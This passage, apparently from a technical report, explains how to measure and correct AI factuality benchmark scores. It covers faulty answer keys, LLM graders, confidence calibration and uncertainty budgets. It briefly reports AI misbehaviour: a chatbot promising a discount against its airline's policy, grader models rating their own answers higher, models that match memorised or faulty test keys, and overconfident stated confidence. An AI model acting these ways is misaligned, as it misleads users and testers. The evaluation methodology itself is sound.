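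This audit may itself be biased, because models proposed some of the corrections and the auditors work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Human experts made the final decisions, but a fluent solution from a model could still have influenced them and moved the answer key towards the models' answers. One correction shows how hard this is to rule out. The question concerned a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each token, and it asked what share of tokens the second accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The audit changed it to exactly 100%, which is right for the algorithm, though the original answer may be right for an actual computer.

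*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a better design for auditing an answer key, again for database queries. The researchers fixed their decision rule before anyone labelled an item, and the experts saw the question and reference answer but no model's answer. The experts received all 73 suspicious items, 40 random items in which an earlier review had found no fault, and 40 more from questions on which automatic checks had never rejected a model's answer. The last group can reveal mistakes shared by the key and the models.

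### Why a perfect score would be suspicious

A truthful system loses marks wherever the key is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for human reviewers who make mistakes, and it works equally well for a faulty key:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Let θ be the system's true share of right answers and r the share marked right. If the marking accepts a share s of the right answers and mistakenly accepts a share α of the wrong ones, then r = sθ + α(1 − θ). With s = 0.97 and α = 0.01, a perfect system scores 97%, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 87.4%, and one that is right half the time scores 49%. Marking errors therefore take more points from better systems. A tester who knows s and α can calculate θ from r, just as a user can correct the reading of a scale with a known error.

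Suppose a system scores 99% on a test of 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer in the key. At most 970 of its 990 marks can be for true answers, so at least 20 must be for false answers that match the key. The system may have seen the key in training, or learned from the same mistaken web pages as the people who wrote it. A legal minimum of 98% on this test would pass this system but fail one that answered every question truthfully, because the truthful system would score only 97%.

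The 97% ceiling isn't exact, because a truthful system can match a faulty key by luck. One SimpleQA question that Wei and colleagues identified as faulty is about an exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce that took place in both 2014 and 2015. Either year is correct, so the system has a fair chance of picking the one in the key.

Errors in an answer key do more harm to a legal pass mark than to a ranking. On the corrected text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, seven models from late 2025 and early 2026 scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher than before. GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43%. The order of the models stayed the same, except that two were no longer tied. A customer could therefore have used the faulty key to choose between them, but an authority with a pass mark of 40% would have wrongly rejected GPT-5.2.

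Correcting an answer key can also uncover real failures. In 2025 Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT published "platinum" versions of fifteen benchmarks, after checking by hand the questions that models appeared to get wrong. Many of the apparent failures were faults in the benchmarks. With those faults removed, the best models of the time still failed some school-level arithmetic problems. Developers could previously have dismissed these failures as noise.

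### Test questions as reference materials

Chemists supply many laboratories with *certified reference materials*, which are samples with trustworthy known values. A hospital laboratory that measures cholesterol, for example, can buy a vial of blood serum with a certificate that lists the assigned value and its uncertainty, say 5.00 ± 0.05 mmol per litre, the method used to establish the value, and an expiry date. If the laboratory's instrument reads 5.30, it reads too high. A test question can serve the same purpose for a generative system, because the tester already knows the answer.

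To match the certificate, each question would need an answer, a source, the date someone last checked the answer and an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong. Numerical answers would also need a range. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources differed by more than 5% and wrote acceptable ranges for the remaining numerical answers. The ranges alone raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. They sensibly treated dates separately, since a 5% tolerance on 1921 would accept any year from 1825 to 2017.

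Some questions have no answer certain enough for a certificate. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) puts ambiguous items from several fact-checking benchmarks in a separate collection instead of labelling each one "true" or "false". Zhai and colleagues label each of their 689 uncertain questions with the reason for the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it. A regulator should leave such questions out of a pass mark, but the test report should still state how many there are. If a third of the questions on a subject are uncertain, it may be too early to set a legal limit for that subject.

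An answer key expires when the world changes, much as serum expires when it degrades. SimpleQA largely avoids this by including only questions whose answers should stay the same. It even rules out the phrase "as of 2023" because that would make the questions contrived. The key lasts longer as a result, but the test excludes much of what people ask a chatbot, such as who the health minister is or whether a train is running. A test on medicines couldn't limit itself to questions with permanent answers, so each question would have to expire when the authority revised the leaflet it was based on.

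The hardest requirement is *commutability*, which means that the reference material behaves like real samples. Freeze-dried serum doesn't always react like fresh blood, so two methods may agree on patients' blood but disagree on the serum. A laboratory that relied on the serum would then introduce an error. To check for this, chemists measure the serum and a set of patients' samples with both methods, and see whether the two methods' results are related in the same way for the serum as for the patients' samples.

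A tester could do the same with two generative systems. Suppose system A scores 60% on the test and B scores 50%, but on a carefully checked sample of users' real questions A scores 93% and B scores 96%. The test isn't commutable for these systems, and a customer who relied on it would pick the wrong one. There is reason to suspect that many published tests have this problem. The original SimpleQA contains 119 questions on when Colombian municipalities were founded, and its annotators kept a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accurate short answers predict accurate long ones.

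Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, want specialists in "model metrology" to close this gap between test and use, much as professional microscope makers took over from scientists who built their own. These specialists would build tests for one constrained task instead of measuring general abilities. Each run would use fresh questions, and an expert in the field would set the rules. Their example is the Air Canada chatbot that promised a discount against the airline's policy. A second language model could play a prankster, a confused customer or an angry, stranded traveller, and the tester could check every reply against the written policy.

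This would make the traceability chain very short, because the airline's policy is a record that creates the fact. But a language model that plays an angry traveller is a substitute for real travellers, as freeze-dried serum is for blood, so someone would have to show that the chatbot fails about as often with simulated travellers as with real ones. Saxon and colleagues also hope to judge replies by fixed rules instead of with another model, which is easy when a reply states a price and much harder when it vaguely promises to "sort something out".

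### Keeping the questions secret

A language model can memorise a test, unlike a cholesterol analyser, which can't memorise a vial. Saxon and colleagues remark that an answer key would get 100% on its own exam. Once questions and answers are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a system with a search tool may find them during the test. Publishers of rankings already retire tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond.

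One remedy is to keep the questions private. Phan and colleagues did this with some of theirs, so that a model scoring much higher on the public questions would arouse suspicion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone further with its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), launched in July (NIST, 2026). Data owners give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests itself. It plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty, which few public rankings do.

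AITE doesn't yet test factuality. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks, all of which combine images with text. Models help to control quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons) in 641 trials, check images of human genome variants in 10,000 and recognise public emergencies in 3,000. The only model listed is an unnamed example from autumn 2025. NIST plans to add language processing, among other themes, and aims to eventually have hundreds of tests. AITE would be well suited to a sealed test of medical or legal facts if someone supplied a good answer key.

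Sealing also requires trust between the tester and the developer. If the tester sends questions to a company's servers, the company can read them. If the company hands over its model instead, it risks exposing its most valuable secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments to address this problem. Even with perfect secrecy, a model will gradually adapt to questions its developer has never seen if the developer submits version after version and keeps whichever scores best.

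Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find. FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, whereas a provider that fails a sealed test can't show that the key was wrong. Independent experts could audit the key before the tester seals it, using a design like the one in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. The tester could also publish the old questions once it has replaced them with a new set. Outsiders would eventually find the remaining errors, but by then some systems would have passed or failed because of them.

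## How can the grader, and the system's own confidence, be calibrated?

Even with a sound answer key, a test needs a grader, and in most open-ended tests the grader is another language model. Each mark it gives is a measurement, so the grader needs calibration in the metrological sense, which means comparing its marks with reference marks from human experts.

Machine-learning researchers usually use "calibration" differently, to mean how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a system has good *confidence calibration*, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. This doesn't measure how good the answers are. A system that is right only 30% of the time has perfect confidence calibration if it always states a confidence of 30%.

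### Why models mark the answers, and how they err

A simple program can check whether an answer contains "1921", but not whether two paragraphs about a disease are correct. Experts can check the paragraphs, but it takes them a long time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, giving 4,960 answers. A doctor who spent five minutes on each answer would need about ten working weeks to mark them all once. Instead, the same eight models ranked the answers.

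When a grader compares two answers, the order in which it sees them can change its verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, puts this effect at up to 10–15 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run the comparison again with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdict changes.

Longer answers also tended to rank higher in Ansari and colleagues' test, where doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight. Some of that may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore included pairs in which the longer answer did contain more, and all five graders chose it in 88% to 100% of cases. But most also favoured longer answers in general, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. A tester can't subtract a standard amount for length, because the right amount depends on the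 grader.

To measure whether models favour their own output, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that same answer. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers carried no names, and adding the names made the gap slightly smaller.

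It is less clear that this is favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task designed to remove the influence of writing style, and the preference disappeared in blind tests. When the work was labelled, graders gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Researchers should therefore check how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from another model. Ansari and colleagues also used only the average opinion of other models as their reference, because their check by physicians is still incomplete. Whatever the cause, a tester can reduce the risk by choosing a grader from a different family of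 models than the system under test.

Graders aren't perfectly consistent either. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which replacing words with synonyms or reordering the list of possible grades changed the grade.

Many of these figures come from judgements of overall quality, where a grader has wide discretion. Checking a date against an answer key leaves much less room for bias. The figures are a good reason to distrust an uncalibrated grader, but a tester has to measure the error in a factuality score on the test that produced it.

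### Correcting the score for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader that marks answers as right or wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In these terms, the formula for a faulty answer key becomes

accepted rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

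accepted rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (accepted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

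An invented example shows what it does. A system answers 1,000 questions, and the grader accepts 90.0% of the answers. Experts supply 200 answers that they have marked right and 100 that they have marked wrong. The grader accepts 98% of the right ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. The corrected score is

(0.900 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.600 / 0.68 = 0.882, or 88.2%

Counting the answers confirms this. If 882 of the 1,000 are right, the grader accepts about 865 of them. It also accepts about 35 of the 118 wrong ones, for a total of about 900 accepted answers.

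With this grader, the raw score overstates true rates below about 94% and understates those above it. It also shrinks differences between systems, because a 10-point gain in the true rate raises the raw score by only 6.8 points.

The correction makes the score less certain. The standard uncertainty of the raw 90.0% comes only from the choice of questions and is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000), or 0.9 points. The corrected score also depends on the sensitivity and specificity, which the tester knows only from samples, and dividing by 0.68 enlarges every error:

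| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 questions are a sample | √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) / 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Sensitivity comes from 200 answers | 0.882 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 200) / 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Specificity comes from 100 answers | 0.118 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) / 0.68 | 0.8 |
| Combined | √(1.4² + 1.3² + 0.8²) | 2.1 |

The result is 88.2% with a standard uncertainty of 2.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 92%. The raw score's interval is less than half as wide, but it is centered on the wrong value.

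### A second method, and when each one fails

The 100 wrong answers are harder to get than the example suggests. Only 12% of this system's answers are wrong, so experts would have to mark about 850 random answers to find 100 wrong ones. Those 850 marks would already let the tester estimate the system's accuracy without the grader, with a standard uncertainty of only 1.1 points. A tester would probably take wrong answers from weaker systems or write them on purpose instead, and then assume that the grader catches the new system's mistakes just as often.

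*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this assumption. Experts mark a random sample of the tested system's own answers, and the tester subtracts the grader's average overstatement in that sample from the grader's score for the full test. If the grader accepts 270 of 300 sampled answers and the experts accept 265, the grader overstates the score by 5/300, or 1.7 points. A full-test score of 90.0% is then corrected to 88.3%. A tuned version gives the grader's marks less weight the less they agree with the experts', and a useless grader's marks get no weight, so the score depends only on the experts' marks.

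Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the uncertainty of each method. For the invented example and 300 expert marks, the results are:

| Method | What the experts mark | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 300 random answers | 1.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 200 right and 100 wrong answers | 2.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 300 random answers | 1.6 points |
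| Tuned version | 300 random answers | 1.4 points |

So in this example, a tester who used the Rogan–Gladen correction would have done slightly better without the grader. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven graders on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, human votes alone gave a less variable estimate than the corrected grader, even if the grader had unlimited answers to mark. The grader did help on an easier benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' test on votes from the same site, the tuned method's intervals were about three times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's.

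Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference fails when the experts' sample doesn't match the test. Suppose the 300 marked answers came from an older version of the system that was right only 70% of the time. The same grader would accept 77.6% of that version's answers, overstating its accuracy by 7.6 points. Subtracting 7.6 points from the new version's 90.0% acceptance rate gives 82.4%, almost six points below its true accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in this case if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions.

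A grader's error rates often differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw marks from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that shared one set of expert checks between the two models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This happened because the grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, compared with 0.68 in the invented example. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate checks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points.

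Fiedler recommends that testers report this number for every system and make weaker claims when it is low. For a legal test, prediction-powered inference with new expert marks for each version seems safer, because a tester can ensure that a sample is random but not that a grader finds one system's mistakes as easily as another's.

Showing that the grader usually agrees with people is not enough to justify raw scores, though testers often rely on it. The grader in the example agrees with the experts on about 95% of answers and still overstates the score by 1.8 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, steady bias stands out more when there is little random scatter. Arawjo's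 software requires at least 15 human marks to calculate a correction, but 15 is far too few for a pass mark.

All these corrections treat the experts' marks as correct, but experts make mistakes and disagree. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers that the experts marked wrong were actually right, and the grader accepted nearly all of them. In that case, the grader rejected about 70 of only 90 wrong answers, so its specificity is 78%, and the corrected score rises from 88.2% to 89.4%. More marks from the same experts would not reveal the error, but marks from a second group might. How often the two groups disagree gives a rough idea of how far the experts' marks can be trusted.

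### Measuring stated confidence

A corrected score describes a system's answers on average. The system's own confidence could help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. A developer can derive that confidence from the token probabilities, though providers often don't disclose them, or from how often the system repeats an answer when asked again. The simplest method is to ask the system to state its confidence as a number.

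ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower is better. If an answer has probability p of being right and the system states s, the expected score is

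p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (s − p)² is zero only when s equals p, so a system does best by stating the true probability. The term p(1 − p) depends on how much the system knows. Random guesses among four options, each with a stated confidence of 25%, score 0.1875 on average even though the confidence is right. The Brier score therefore measures both knowledge and calibration. To measure calibration alone, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*.

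Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. The model was badly overconfident when asked to recall exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

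*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no model well calibrated overall on proof tasks. The best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had expected calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. But GPT-5.2's confidence was almost exactly right for the answers it was most sure of, with an error of 0.008, and users are most likely to accept those answers without checking.

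### Can users rely on it?

The main objection is that a system can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on particular topics. Suppose a system gives 500 answers at 90% confidence and 450 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 400 of the answers concern general facts and 384 of those (96%) are right, the system is underconfident on general facts. The other 100 concern drug doses, and only 66 are right. A patient who asks about a dose and reads "90% sure" has been badly misled, even though 90% is the correct figure across all 500 answers.

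Something like this happens with real models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small audit by a company, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% on questions about charts and was right 97.1% of the time. On questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, its stated confidence was again about 98%, but it was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents, though less so when irrelevant files surrounded the evidence, and it was underconfident on the charts. The audit had only 34 underlying chart questions and 41 document questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a 15-point difference between the two kinds of task is hard to attribute to chance.

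A chatbot generates its stated confidence by the same process as its answer, unlike a measuring instrument, whose stated uncertainty comes from a calibration and an uncertainty budget. The chatbot's confidence therefore needs its own calibration. Once a tester has found that answers about financial documents given with 98% confidence are right 82% of the time, the provider can display 82% instead. The corrected figure still doesn't show which answers are wrong. A system that states 82% for every answer and is right 82% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

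Unlike an uncertainty of ±5 g in a weight, 90% confidence in a dose doesn't indicate how large the error may be. A wrong dose could be slightly too high or ten times too high. Many systems express doubt in words, which people may interpret differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and found that models often use words like "possible" to express much less doubt than people understand by them. A single confidence figure for a long answer can't show which claim is doubtful. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) conclude from a systematic review that existing metrics don't capture the meaning of longer texts well.

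A provider could answer the main objection by calibrating confidence separately for each topic, but this takes a lot of expert work. Checking one confidence level near 90% to within about 3 points takes some 400 marked answers, so checking five levels in each of ten topics would take about 20,000. A medicines chatbot that covers only doses, interactions and side effects would need about 6,000. Its provider could reduce this further by showing only two levels, such as "reliable" and "check this with a pharmacist".

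## How uncertain is a factuality score?

The invented system in the grader example scored 88.2% after correction, with a standard uncertainty of 2.1 points. That uncertainty covers only the choice of questions and the grader. The score could also be off because rewording the questions would have changed the answers, the answer key contains mistakes, or real users ask about different things. An uncertainty budget has to include all of these sources.

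### Building the budget

Laboratories follow JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide known as the GUM. Its method starts with a formula that includes everything that could noticeably affect the result. For the corrected score, the tester starts with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses the share of answers the grader accepts, the grader's sensitivity and its specificity, and then adds a correction for each remaining effect. A correction can be uncertain even if its best estimate is zero.

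Each input needs a standard uncertainty, an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A *Type A* evaluation calculates it from repeated observations, such as the grader's verdicts on 1,000 answers. A *Type B* evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. In one of JCGM's examples, a handbook lists a figure for how much copper expands when heated and gives only a limit, a, that the error should not exceed. If all values within ±a of the figure seem equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. The formula for the total uncertainty treats both types alike.

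A *sensitivity coefficient* is the amount by which the result changes when an input changes by one unit. In the grader example, ignoring the sign, the coefficient is 0.118/0.68 = 0.17 for specificity and 0.882/0.68 = 1.30 for sensitivity. The estimated specificity had a standard uncertainty of 4.6 points but added only 0.8 points to the uncertainty of the score. The estimated sensitivity had a standard uncertainty of only 1.0 point but added 1.3 points. With money for another 100 expert marks, the tester should therefore spend it on right answers, even though the grader is much worse at judging wrong ones.

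The tester multiplies each uncertainty by its coefficient and, if the inputs are independent, combines them by the same square-root rule as for the shop scale. All the inputs in this budget are invented:

| Source of uncertainty | Basis | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sampling and grading | The calculation for the grader example | A | 2.1 |
| Prompt wording | Scores with five different wordings | A | 1.0 |
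| Answer-key errors | Judged limits of ±1 point, divided by √3 | B | 0.6 |
| Mismatch between test questions and real use | Judged limits of ±3.5 points, divided by √3 | B | 2.0 |
| Combined | √(2.1² + 1.0² + 0.6² + 2.0²) | | 3.1 |
| Expanded, with k = 2 | 2 × 3.1 | | about 6 |

The tester multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by the *coverage factor*, k, which is 2 here, as it was for the scale. The usual 95% confidence level applies only if the errors roughly follow a bell curve, in which case the system's accuracy is between roughly 82% and 94%. JCGM wants laboratories to always state k so that others can recover the standard uncertainty and use it in their own uncertainty budgets.

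Because the entries are squared, the large ones account for most of the total. Eliminating the effect of prompt wording would reduce the total only from 3.1 to 3.0 points. Even with unlimited questions and a perfect grader, 2.3 points would remain, mostly from the mismatch with real use.

### Why 9,622 questions can be worth about 1,000

The square-root rule fails when errors are related. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series to make a resistance of 10,000 ohms. All ten were calibrated against the same standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. The square-root rule gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total, but the right figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard shifts all ten resistors in the same direction and nothing cancels out.

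Test questions can be related in the same way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for related questions, was 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore contained about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error. On another reading test, RACE-H, clustering added only 10%, so a tester has to calculate the effect for each test.

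Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example, so far treated as unrelated, are actually five questions on each of 200 medicines, and the correlation between marks for the same medicine is 0.3. The sampling variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. This raises the sampling part of the first entry from 1.4 to 2.1 points and the combined uncertainty from 3.1 to 3.5 points.

The usual formula also fails on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that it suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually gives error bars that are far too small with fewer than a few hundred. For example, if a system answers all 30 questions on children's doses correctly, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 30) = 0, as if the tester knew for certain that the system never errs. A simple Bayesian calculation that initially treats every error rate as equally likely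 gives a 95% interval for accuracy from about 89% to 99.9%. A legal test could easily have this problem, since the most dangerous questions may be only a small part of it.

The mathematics for all of this already exists. Every method in *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, is decades old, so testers mostly have to decide to use these methods.

### Asking again, and asking differently

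A generative system can answer the same question differently on two runs, so its score can change too. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran four small open models through four benchmarks 50 times with matched settings. They calculated how often a single run would put two models in the opposite order from their average scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this happened in 10% to 42% of runs, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A test of school maths separated most pairs well, but two models that were 0.1 points apart on it swapped places in 40% of runs.

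The budget has no separate entry for this variation because the first entry already includes it. When a system answers each question once, the spread of its marks reflects both which questions happened to be on the test and which answers the system happened to generate. A separate entry would count the same effect twice, which JCGM warns against.

A tester can reduce the second kind of luck by asking each question several times and averaging the marks. If a question's average mark varies between questions with variance V, and the marks for a single question vary with average variance W, the variance of the score from n questions with K answers each is

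(V + W/K) / n

Asking each question repeatedly reduces only W. In Miller's example, where every level of difficulty is equally common, W is twice V. Two answers per question reduce the score's variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead. If the system gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it will always get it right at temperature zero, and if it gets the question right 40% of the time, it will always get it wrong. This moves the variation from W to V, where repetition can't reduce it. The score can also shift, from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples, and it then applies to a setting that users may never encounter.

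The wording of a prompt can affect a score more than chance does. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, used five versions of each prompt. On a multiple-choice reading test, the average score across all models varied from about 0.37 to 0.57 between versions, though on many other tasks the five scores were close together. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changing the input without changing its meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21%, and that leading models were sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. The 1.0 point in the budget is therefore modest, and a tester shouldn't copy it from one test to another.

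The tester can measure the uncertainty due to wording by experiment. Suppose five wordings, each run several times to average out chance, give scores of 89.3, 87.2, 88.5, 87.0 and 89.0. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, which is the uncertainty due to wording if the published score comes from a single wording. If the tester publishes the average of all five, this uncertainty falls to 1.0/√5, or less than 0.5 points.

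This works only if the five wordings resemble what users type. If users make spelling mistakes that lower the score by 4 points, the test's tidy wording biases the score upward, and widening the interval doesn't correct that bias. JCGM's rule is to correct a known systematic effect and include only the correction's uncertainty in the uncertainty budget.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

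*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) identifies an ambiguity in most benchmark scores. They could refer to *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, or to *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Suppose a system always gets the same 900 of 1,000 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, because another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is also about 90%, but with a standard uncertainty of 0.9 percentage points, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score.

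Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard, which is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. They compared ways of calculating the 95% intervals. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Another also uses no statistical model but takes account of several trials per question. The third is a *generalized linear mixed model*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, describes what happened to the intervals on GPQA-Diamond:

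| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Several trials per question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The methods produced similar estimated scores, but some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the benchmark questions, but there was too little evidence that it would also do better on similar questions.

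A mixed model estimates how able each system is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form, if p is the probability of a right answer,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (0), a 62% chance if the difficulty is 1.5, and a 97% chance if it is −1.5. The model treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. This extra assumption makes the estimates from the same answers more precise, but it could be wrong. A question about Portuguese law might be easy for one system and hard for another that is better overall, and a single difficulty number can't represent that. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions, but notes that they also provide some ways to check them.

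The difficulty estimates showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for them. If a question is unexpectedly difficult, the answer key may also be wrong.

A mixed model can also separate V, the variation between questions, from W, the variation within them. A set of models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. A tester should therefore put more of the effort into writing new questions for the table task, and into repeating existing ones for the logic task.

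Other researchers have started to use the method. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a study of how AI papers report environmental impact, asked several models yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. It found no strong evidence that four of them, including the small Haiku 4.5, differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, it compared the models' answers, not whether those answers were correct. Two models can answer yes equally often but for different papers, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

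Generalized accuracy is usually the better quantity to measure for a legal declaration of accuracy, because customers will ask questions that are not in the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the test covers everything that matters, such as the maximum dose of every medicine on a national list. The uncertainty interval should then be narrower, because the test questions are not a sample from a larger set.

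Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test. Miller describes this larger set of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The questions in a typical benchmark are not a random sample of that set, or of the questions users ask. A very narrow interval for generalized accuracy can therefore be correct but far from the accuracy users experience.

### Can a tester defend a judged entry?

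This is why the budget includes 2.0 points for the mismatch between the test and real use. That entry is almost as large as the one for sampling and grading, and it accounts for 41% of the combined variance. But it rests on a judgement that accuracy in real use is within 3.5 points of accuracy on the test.

The GUM offers some support for including an entry for the mismatch between the sample and the measurand. It lists an unrepresentative sample among the possible sources of uncertainty, and leaving the entry out would amount to judging that the mismatch is exactly zero. The GUM also accepts that a Type B evaluation, which relies on judgement, can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, which relies on statistical analysis of repeated observations. A standard deviation calculated from only ten observations, for example, is itself uncertain by 24%.

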